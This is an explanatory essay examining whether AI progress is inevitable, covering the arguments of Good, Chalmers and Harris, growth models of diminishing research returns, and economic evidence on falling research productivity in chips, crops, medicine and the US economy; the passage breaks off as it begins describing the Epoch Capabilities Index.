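# Is continued AI progress guaranteed? Diminishing research returns and the claim of inevitability

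## What does the claim that AI progress is inevitable say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks that people use their intelligence for, such as translating a text, writing software or proving a theorem. These machines have improved for decades, and many writers conclude from this that AI will keep improving and that any steady improvement must eventually produce transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to remake the world. This claim is the inevitability premise.

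"Transformative" has a stronger meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, uses the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The usual short version is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser found that most readers took the definition to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, so he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution far exceeds the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. The definition is still imprecise.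 *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several versions and objects that even if AI outperformed people in a wide array of jobs, it would be far from obvious what makes the resulting change "comparable".

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Machines are improving.
2. The improvement will continue.
3. Continued improvement eventually reaches any given level of capability.
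4. At some level of capability, AI transforms the world.

Therefore AI will eventually transform the world.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is a prediction about people, money and materials as well as about science. The third looks like simple arithmetic, and writers often leave it unstated. Someone who walks a mile a day along a road will reach every town on it, and progress in capability is supposed to work the same way. The fourth is a claim about economies, since a machine can be very capable and still change little.

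None of the four steps is about speed, which distinguishes the inevitability premise from the better-known singularity hypothesis. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, breaks that hypothesis into a quantity (the general intelligence of self-improving machines), a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will end in a break in human history. A person can reject the claim of acceleration and still hold the inevitability premise.

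### Good, Chalmers and Harris

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good applied "unquestionably" only to what would happen once such a machine existed. He was more careful about whether anyone would build one, which he thought "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

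Forty-five years later, the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument with explicit conditions in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence: "AI", which is at least human level; "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and "AI++", which is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+, where "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is "anything that prevents intelligent systems (human or artificial) from manifesting their capacities" to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, a lack of desire to go on, and active prevention.

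Chalmers deliberately keeps that definition narrow. If anything that stopped superintelligence from arriving counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be close to trivial: superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. A defeater in his sense blocks a capacity that exists. If AI research became too hard, the capacity to build the next machine would be missing, so this would not count as a defeater. The phrase "absent defeaters" therefore doesn't exclude that possibility, and Chalmers has to rule it out with a separate assumption, his proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

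In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris makes the boldest claim of the three. He makes three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will continue to improve their machines, and human beings do not stand at or near the peak of intelligence. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, presents these as all one needs to accept to see superintelligent AI as inevitable. But Harris adds a further assumption when he discusses the first: "the rate of progress doesn't matter", since any progress is enough. He relies on neither exponential growth nor Moore's law (the regular doubling of computer hardware's capacity): "We just need to keep going." This further assumption is the third step of the argument above, and Harris treats it as an observation that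 needs no defence.

Harris allows a small exception, "unless we are interrupted". He argues that only the destruction of civilisation as we know it could halt improvement permanently. When researchers reassure the public that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, Harris calls that argument "a total non sequitur" because, he says, nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such machines safely.

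| | Good | Chalmers | Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the improvement | Machines that design better machines | People first, then machines | People first, then machines |
| How sure is the outcome? | "Unquestionably", once an ultraintelligent machine exists | Likely enough to take very seriously | Certain if the three assumptions hold |
| Stated exception | None after that point | "Absent defeaters" | "Unless we are interrupted" |
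| Timing | Probably before 2000 | Within centuries | Irrelevant |

More recent statements rely on demand. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that AI agents able to replace human labour entirely "will inevitably be created" because they will be so much more useful than tools that merely assist. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls the passage ahead "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Demand supports the claim that people will keep trying, but it doesn't show how much progress they will make.

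In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as disagreements about the philosophy of technological change, past and future, much more than about material facts. That fits the arguments above, which contain almost no measurements. Parts of the inevitability premise can be measured, though, and measuring them requires a few terms.

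### What improves, and what it costs

Present-day AI progress consists of improvements in models, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically. Computers run the program on enormous amounts of example material, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly to bring the next attempt closer. Training a leading model takes a vast number of these adjustments and therefore a great deal of computing power, or compute, which researchers measure by the number of operations performed or the chips available.

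A developer who wants a better model can use more compute or use compute more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the second as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. A method that halves the compute required therefore doubles efficiency. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to predict text as well as the 2019 language model GPT-2, the paper reports that better methods cut the requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

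Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains a new model with ten times the compute of its old one and methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises twentyfold. The company would get the same increase by keeping the old methods and using twenty times the compute.

Better methods come from research, which takes effort. Research effort means all the inputs to AI research: the researchers' work, the compute they use for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do some of the research themselves. Research productivity is the proportional progress that each unit of this effort yields. Suppose a laboratory of 100 people raises algorithmic efficiency by 50% in one year, and some years later it takes 200 people with twice as many computers to achieve another 50% increase in a year. Progress is as fast as before even though research productivity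 has halved, so the drop can't be seen by looking only at the models.

That laboratory faces diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of progress takes more research effort than the one before. Thorstad illustrates this with a person fishing in a deep pond who never puts a fish back. The first catches take minutes, because the fish in the shallows are easy to fool. The remaining fish are warier and live deeper, so a catch takes hours, then days, then weeks. The angler could still catch the same number of fish every day for a while by bringing more friends with rods each time.

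### Five ways the argument can fail

Chalmers sorts the obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups: ability might not build on itself, it might not carry over to the abilities people care about, or something might prevent its use. The inevitability premise is not about an explosion, but much the same obstacles, five in all, apply to it.

1. Capability has a ceiling. The laws of physics might set one, or designers might reach a point from which no available change makes the machine better. A ceiling refutes the argument only if it lies below the level at which AI becomes transformative. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to a limit of this kind.

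2. Gains shrink too fast. Here there need be no barrier at all, and researchers never stop finding improvements. Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. He calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle", though he thinks that the gains might just as well grow. Cunningham and colleagues name diminishing returns as one reason why Good's explosion may not follow, even with machines doing the research.

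3. Research inputs stop growing. Money, chips, electricity and trained people all come from a finite economy. Chalmers remarks that most feedback loops in nature run out of steam for lack of resources such as energy, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. A war or another disaster that wrecked the laboratories would be the extreme case.

4. People choose to stop. Governments could forbid the research, or those who do it could lose the wish to continue. Chalmers considered this the likeliest kind of defeater, while Harris maintains that "there's no brake to pull". When Chalmers raised the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not step in, because a ban would only make it likelier that a foreign power got there first.

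5. Capability rises without transforming much. A machine might become superb at programming and gain little in its ability to solve scientific or social problems. Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar line between "narrow" capabilities, such as doing well on tests of AI research, and the "broad" ones on which most economic value depends. Progress in the first could race ahead of progress in the second.

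Progress is most at risk when each advance takes more research effort than the last and nobody can supply more. If research effort grows quickly enough, it can hide falling productivity for decades, as the growing party of anglers does at the pond. If productivity never fell, a fixed number of researchers could keep up the same rate of progress indefinitely.

### "Never" and "not for a very long time"

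Forecasts that got the date wrong don't count against the claim that something will happen eventually. Chalmers lists several forecasts by earlier writers. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, in an essay he later marked as obsolete. Neither prediction came true. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

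"Eventually" permits a very wide range of dates. Thorstad works out how long a quantity takes to grow a thousandfold. It takes twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years, almost 350 years if it grows by 2 per cent a year, and nearly 3,500 years if it grows by 0.2 per cent a year. All three rates satisfy Harris's condition that the machines keep improving, but a parliament deciding what to do about AI in this decade would treat them quite differently, and might reasonably treat the slowest as "never".

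Some obstacles would prevent AI from ever reaching the transformative level, while others might only delay it. A ceiling below that level would prevent it permanently. A ban may only cause a delay, since a later government can lift it, and a shortage of chips or power may also end eventually. If AI's gains shrink slowly, it still reaches the transformative level, perhaps centuries late, but if they shrink fast enough, it can improve every year forever without getting there.

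## Does steady improvement guarantee that any level will be reached?

Improvement can continue forever without reaching a given level, because each gain can be smaller than the last. A walker who covers a mile every day eventually passes every town on the road. But suppose the distance halves each day, from one mile on the first day to half a mile on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. Each day's walk covers half the remaining distance to the two-mile mark, so the walker keeps getting closer to that mark but never reaches it, let alone a town three miles out. The third step of the argument for inevitability, that continued improvement eventually reaches any given level, is therefore false as it stands.

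Shrinking gains don't always have this effect. A second walker covers one mile on the first day, half a mile on the second, a third of a mile on the third, a quarter on the fourth, and so on. The third and fourth days together add more than half a mile, and so do the next four days, and the eight after that. This walker can always add another half mile by walking for long enough, and so eventually passes every town. But the time needed grows very quickly. Five miles takes 83 days, ten miles takes almost 34 years, and twenty miles takes about 750,000 years.

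Mathematicians call the first kind of sum convergent and the second divergent. Both walkers slow down, and they are hard to tell apart for the first few days, so knowing that gains are shrinking isn't enough to determine which kind of sum they form.

Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence halves with each generation. Compounded forever, these gains would make the machine only about 21 per cent more intelligent than it was at the start. He grants that intelligence could keep increasing without ever reaching superintelligence, and he answers this objection by measuring the increases as ratios. If every generation is at least 10 per cent better than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times better than the starting point. That argument works, but diminishing returns put the guaranteed 10 per cent in doubt.

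Chalmers also notes that such an argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. A score on a 100-question test has to level off, even if the ability it measures keeps improving. Algorithmic efficiency is a better measure because a doubling means the same thing at every level.

### Jones's equation

To find out which walker research resembles, one needs a rule for how much progress a given amount of effort buys at each level. The standard rule comes from the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this prediction, and he proposed a modified model. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, with algorithmic efficiency, A, as the thing that research improves.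 If R is research effort, the equation is:

rate of improvement = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The rate of improvement is how much A rises per year. A full version of the formula also has a constant in front, which depends on the units and doesn't affect the argument.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort raises the current rate of improvement. If λ is 1, doubling the effort immediately doubles the rate. If λ is ½, doubling the effort raises the rate by only about 41 per cent, perhaps because many researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call a number like λ an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

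The exponent β (beta) is how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

In this equation, diminishing returns mean that β is greater than 0. If β is 0, the same effort yields the same percentage growth at every level of efficiency. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth from the same effort.

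When β lies between 0 and 1, past discoveries still make researchers more productive, as Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Each 10 per cent improvement nevertheless gets harder, because it is a larger absolute step than the last and the help from past discoveries grows more slowly than the step size. Steps of a fixed absolute size get harder only when β exceeds 1.

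### Frozen effort and growing effort

If a laboratory keeps the same staff and chips year after year, R^λ is constant, and the equation implies that A^β rises by the same amount every year. (The rate of change of A^β is β · A^(β−1) times the rate of change of A, and the powers of A cancel.) A therefore eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β), where t is time. This means that efficiency rises in a straight line if β is 1, and eventually like the square root of time if β is 2.

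Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, give the exact path. In the symbols used here, with A₀ for the starting level and g for the initial growth rate, it is:

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

For any finite β, this quantity passes every level, even though its growth rate falls towards zero. Groth and colleagues wrote the paper partly to correct a habit among economists of treating any growth slower than exponential as stagnation. They quote a 1998 article that wrongly says development "grinds to a halt" under these conditions. They also fit the formula to post-war income per head in a sample of rich countries and get values of β from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. They don't claim that the formula describes those economies better than a gradual return to exponential growth would.

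The terms used in writing about AI can lead to the same mistake. Cunningham and colleagues call this slowing regime "fizzling out", and the research group Epoch AI contrasts "foom" with "fizzle" in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Progress that fizzles in this sense still eventually passes every level.

Now let effort grow by a steady percentage instead. Efficiency can grow steadily too only if the fraction R^λ / A^β stays constant, so its top and bottom have to grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore:

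growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Progress settles onto this path. If efficiency rises above it, A^β outgrows R^λ and growth slows, and if efficiency falls below it, growth speeds up. Growth along the path is exponential and doesn't slow, because the growth in effort exactly offsets diminishing returns.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so those two rates are enough to estimate it. If r is 1, efficiency doubles each time effort doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples. Epoch AI's estimates of r for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1.

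The time needed to reach a given level of efficiency depends heavily on how fast effort grows. For example, if λ and β are both 1 and effort triples every year, efficiency also triples every year, and a hundredfold gain takes about 4.2 years.

If effort is instead frozen at its first-day level, and β is 1, efficiency rises in a straight line at its initial pace. Efficiency that triples in a year is growing at any moment by about 1.1 times its current level per year (the natural logarithm of 3), because growth compounds within the year. Starting from 1 and rising by 1.1 a year, efficiency takes about 90 years to reach 100. Ten years into the freeze, it is already growing by only 9 per cent a year.

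Given the initial pace, the severity of the slowdown after a freeze depends only on β, not on the return to research. If λ and β are both ½, r is still 1 and the hundredfold gain still takes 4.2 years while effort triples annually, but it takes only 16 years under a freeze. If they are both 2, the gain takes about 4,550 years under a freeze. Jones finds a similar sensitivity to β in an economy whose technology is improving by 2 per cent a year when its long-run rate is 1 per cent. Growth takes 203 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate if β is 0.2, and 14 years if β is 3.

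So in this model diminishing returns slow progress and never end it, as long as somebody keeps up the effort. Harris's "eventually" survives, but the same equation, with the same return to research, allows it to mean a few years or several millennia. (If AI systems supplied the effort themselves, R would rise along with A, and the growth of effort would no longer be an outside assumption.)

### Effort that shrinks

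The proviso about keeping up the effort is a serious one. Jones works out what happens if R falls by a steady percentage, a case that interests him because birth rates in many countries now imply shrinking populations. Efficiency then approaches a finite level and never passes it:

highest level = A₀ · (1 + β·g / (λ·η))^(1/β)

Here η (eta) is the rate at which effort shrinks. In the example with λ and β at 1, if effort falls by 10 per cent a year from the start instead of tripling or staying constant, efficiency can never rise above about 11 times its starting level.

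| Gain in efficiency | Effort triples every year | Effort frozen | Effort falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 8.2 years | 19 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 90 years | Never |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 909 years | Never |

The word "never" appears in the last column because the total research effort, even over all future time, is finite. A laboratory that shrinks by a tenth every year will only ever do about nine and a half years' work at its original scale. Efficiency in this example would therefore level off even without diminishing returns (β = 0), though at about 34,000 times its starting level. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, applies the same reasoning to whole economies. If population fell by 1 per cent a year, income per person in his model would level off at 60 to 90 per cent above today's.

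Diminishing returns can still cause such a decline indirectly, by making research a worse investment every year. Groth and colleagues consider a planner who divides a constant population between research and production. Growth can go on forever if the planner cares about future people as much as present ones, but if the planner discounts the future at any constant rate, however small, everyone eventually moves into production and growth stops. Companies and their investors do discount the future, so constant research effort isn't guaranteed.

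### Harsher laws and ceilings

Jones's equation is an assumption about how research returns diminish, and they might diminish faster. In many such cases, progress would still eventually pass every level. If each unit of progress takes twice as much effort as the one before, the tenth takes 512 times as long as the first at constant effort, but it and every later unit still arrive. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers machines that improve at a rate proportional to the logarithm of their own intelligence. Their intelligence grows roughly as T · log(T) over a time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. That is a good reason to doubt the "unquestionable" explosion Good predicted, but not a reason to think that the machines would stay below any particular level.

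With constant effort, improvement can stay below a level forever only if its rate fades to nothing as it nears that level. If the rate at that level were still above zero, researchers would get there and go past it. In Jones's equation the rate may become tiny, but it is never zero at any finite efficiency. A ceiling therefore has to enter as something extra. The simplest way is to multiply by a factor that vanishes at the maximum possible efficiency, M:

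rate of improvement = R^λ · A^(1−β) · (1 − A/M)

More effort brings A close to M sooner but can't take it beyond M. The first walker, who gains 1 mile, then ½, then ¼ and so on, never gets past two miles, whether or not a law of physics sets that limit.

A ceiling is hard to detect when efficiency is far below it. In the version above, with β at 1, progress at a tenth of the ceiling behaves as if β were 1.1. The apparent β rises to 2 at half the ceiling and 10 at nine-tenths. Researchers who measured β while efficiency was low would find ordinary diminishing returns, fit Jones's equation to them, and predict that efficiency could rise without limit. That prediction would come from the form of the equation, since data gathered far below a ceiling fit equations with and without one almost equally well.

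Engineers sometimes know how far a particular component can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 per cent efficiency, engineers can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. A limit on one part can also limit the whole. If the compute needed for training is the sum of what two processes use, and one of them can't be made to use less, then improving the other can save no more than the compute it currently uses.

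Algorithmic efficiency must have a ceiling, because every method needs some computation to train a model. Better methods alone therefore can't deliver every level of capability, however long research continues. Developers at the ceiling could still raise effective compute by buying more chips.

Thorstad uses world population to show how wrong an extrapolation can be when growth levels off like this. Population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

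## Have ideas become harder to find in other fields?

In almost every field economists have studied, the same percentage improvement takes more research than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence, covering computer chips, crops, medicine and the US economy. The paper was co-written by Charles Jones, whose equation appears above, and includes estimates of β, the exponent that measures how quickly research gets harder.

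### How to measure research productivity

Research productivity in this study is a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues calculate that number by dividing all spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. Unlike a headcount, this includes the laboratories, instruments and materials that researchers use. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an evidence review for the OECD. An industry that spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, has 1,000 effective researchers. If it spends $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, it still has 1,000, even if half the money goes on equipment and the industry employs only 500.

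To calculate β, they set λ to 1, which means that doubling the effort immediately doubles the rate of improvement. Research productivity is then proportional to 1/A^β, so β equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, a continuously compounded growth rate of 35 per cent a year. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D budgets of more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they multiplied the budget by the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. Research effort in 2014 was more than 18 times its 1971 level, but the doublings came no faster, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8 per cent a year.

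US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009 they grew by about 1.5 per cent a year on average, while research aimed at raising them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop and on what counts as relevant research.

In medicine, one measure of output is the number of new drugs US regulators approve each year. That number showed little trend for decades, although research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then recovered to a fifth of their 1970 level. Bloom and colleagues also studied cancer and heart disease, measuring effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials, and found that each year of life saved took more and more of them.

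For the whole US economy, the measure of output is total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Growth in total factor productivity has slowed since the 1930s, while research effort has risen about twentyfold. Bloom and colleagues put the fall in research productivity at 5.3 per cent a year in *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, a summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth per person constant.

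One weakness of the method is the wage. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, and graduate pay then rises more slowly than pay for a given level of talent. Dividing by it would exaggerate the growth in effort. In the paper's *Online Appendix* (2019), Bloom and colleagues redo the calculations with wages that grow one percentage point a year faster. The falls get smaller but don't go away:

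| Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Total factor productivity, chip industry | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity, US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to −6.3% | 2.9 to 5.5 |
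| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −2.3% to −5.1% | 2.6 to 5.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +2.3% to −2.4% | −1.7 to 1.8 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | – |
| Total factor productivity, US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips because it measures the fall per unit of progress, and chips progressed much more. Research productivity fell by about 13 per cent for each doubling of transistor numbers, but by more than 80 per cent for each doubling of the economy's productivity. The return to research, r, is therefore about 5 for chips and 0.4 for the economy.

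### Why research might get harder

The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Another is that they now have more to learn before they reach the frontier of their field. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the equation) found in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams.

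Duplicated work could have a similar effect. Akcigit and Liu suggested in 2016 that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's failed research, which can happen when firms don't disclose their failures. Some research also adds little even when it succeeds, such as developing a "me too" drug that is barely better than existing treatments but wins customers from a competitor. Clancy lists institutional causes, including private companies doing less basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and pressure on scientists to collect citations. Governments and universities could in principle reverse some of these.

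The cause affects forecasts. Using up the easy ideas and needing longer training both raise β, which determines how progress slows once research effort stops growing, while duplicated research lowers λ. But duplication alone can't explain the chip record. If it were the only cause, β would be 0. Because the growth rate stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, λ would also have to be 0, meaning the extra researchers contributed nothing.

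Bloom and colleagues attribute the entire decline to β. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an online essay, objects that their data can't justify this, since infinitely many combinations of the model's parameters fit the same record. The essay compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel for the same acceleration. The engine may have diminishing returns built into it, but the car may also be climbing a hill or need repair.

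### Percentages or absolute gains?

Some critics object to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. Clancy illustrates their view with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields climbed from about 100 bushels per acre towards 150, the annual gain fell from 1.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth, but did not fall when measured in bushels.

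Bloom and colleagues chose percentages because in standard theory incomes grow at a steady percentage only if technology does. The choice matters less than it seems, because steps of a fixed absolute size also get harder once β exceeds 1. In the table, β exceeds 1 for the whole economy, agriculture and most of the crop estimates. The medical figures are counts of drugs and years of life, not percentages.

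Chips are the case where the answer depends on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. In absolute terms, a unit of research effort added over 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. Few people would measure chips that way, because a few thousand extra transistors would have doubled a chip's capacity in 1971 and would make no noticeable difference today. Percentages suit chips better, and they suit algorithmic efficiency in AI for the same reason.

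A related criticism is that the study follows old technologies as they mature. Guzey and Rischel, whom Clancy cites, argue that progress consists mostly of new kinds of technology, as when people invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. The medical results partly address this criticism, since years of life saved reflect antibiotics, chemotherapy and all later treatments. The figures for the whole economy also partly address it, although total factor productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to technology, such as consumers' shift towards services.

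Clancy finds considerable agreement about the data. Across many measures, steady percentage progress has required growing research effort. There are few exceptions, and several of them ended at least a decade ago. Most measures of pure science show a similar pattern. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 per cent of science Nobel Prizes went to discoveries published in the preceding 20 years. The share is now closer to 50 per cent, though a growing backlog of deserving work could also explain the decline. Clancy doesn't conclude that ideas are literally harder to find, because nobody has counted ideas directly.

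### What happens inside firms

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from productivity, so anything else that slows productivity looks like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to count ideas more directly, using patents for all private US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. In these data too, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 per cent, it gained about 2.6 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held steady, while the part of growth that firms' own patents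 don't explain weakened.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Their measure also differs from the one they criticise. In Jones's equation with λ set to 1, the number of new ideas per unit of effort is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is below 1. A research dollar can therefore yield more patents than before but a smaller percentage gain in A. The patent data are evidence against a β as high as 2.5 for the whole economy, but they fit a β between 0 and 1 quite well.

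*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) studies US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the extra output from an additional dollar of accumulated research has doubled since the 1970s. Bloom and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that research productivity in private firms fell by 8 to 10 per cent a year. Ando and colleagues reply that managers should have noticed such a fall and cut their research budgets, but they raised them. They argue that growth has been slow because rivals' research has improved too, which makes each innovation obsolete sooner and shortens the time it earns money. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals, and a design that Lotus released in 1983 replaced it as market leader.

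The same example shows why a firm's returns are an unreliable guide to overall progress, since some of Lotus's gains were VisiCalc's losses. Research can become more profitable for firms even while each percentage point of progress across the industry costs more. Managers may also raise research budgets because their markets have grown, since even a small improvement is worth more in a larger market.

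*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, blames markets for slow productivity growth. An economy's productivity depends on both how productive each firm is and how much business the best firms win, so it can stagnate despite good new ideas if they aren't widely used. The essay cites a study by Decker and colleagues in which US firms' own productivity grew as fast as before, on average, but less productive firms gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of a related decline in competition to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders.

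Weaker competition could plausibly explain slow growth in the whole economy, and perhaps in crop yields. It explains little about chips, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on which company wins the market. Drug approvals don't depend on sales either. The firm-level studies therefore weaken the economy-wide estimate of β much more than the estimate for chips.

### Who becomes a researcher

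Research productivity could also fall because the people doing research have changed. If the most gifted people go into research first, each expansion of the profession brings in people less suited to it, and average productivity falls even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show that this mechanism can make research productivity decline, but only while research draws a growing share of workers.

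The adjusted wages in the table are a rough test of this idea, and the results hold up. Measuring effort in money also partly corrects for differences in ability, since less able researchers count for less if they earn less. For this idea to explain the whole decline in chips, the average researcher in 2014 would have to be about one-eighteenth as productive as the average researcher in 1971 on equally hard problems. Changes in who does research may well explain part of the decline, but hardly all of it.

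### What the chip record implies for AI

Chip makers doubled transistor numbers every two years for decades despite falling research productivity, because their research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year. Jones's equation gives a rough idea of what would have happened if that effort had stayed at its 1971 level. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, transistor numbers would have multiplied by about 1,000 by 2014, instead of about three million, and each doubling would by then have taken eight years. With β at 2.5, as in the estimate for the whole economy, they would have grown only about fourfold.

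Nobody can infer β for AI from corn or transistors, because the estimates above range from below 0 to above 6 and differ widely even between crops. But it is risky to assume that β is 0 for AI, since economists have found a nonzero β in almost every field they have measured.

The dispute over firms matters for how much AI systems that do research would help the economy. If falling research productivity is the main constraint on growth, a large supply of these systems is the obvious remedy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes this implication, then disputes it using findings by Fort and colleagues, one of whom, Goldschlag, works at the think tank. If the obstacle is in markets, more research would do less for growth, though AI itself could keep improving.

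Chips also show that growing effort may not keep up the pace indefinitely. Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder and notes that few people expect the doubling to continue at the old rate. He still considers overall progress in chips robust because engineers now improve them in other ways, such as by reducing their energy use.

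## How fast is AI improving, and how much of that comes from better methods?

The best AI models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, according to the broadest available index. In February 2026, OpenAI's models also began improving several times faster at predicting text. Companies have also been using more compute, so these trends alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from better methods. To separate the two, researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency (A in Jones's equation), but their estimates differ widely.

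### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is useful for only a few years, because at first every model fails it and before long every leading model gets nearly everything right. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ. Each test item has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a sister index of mathematical ability:

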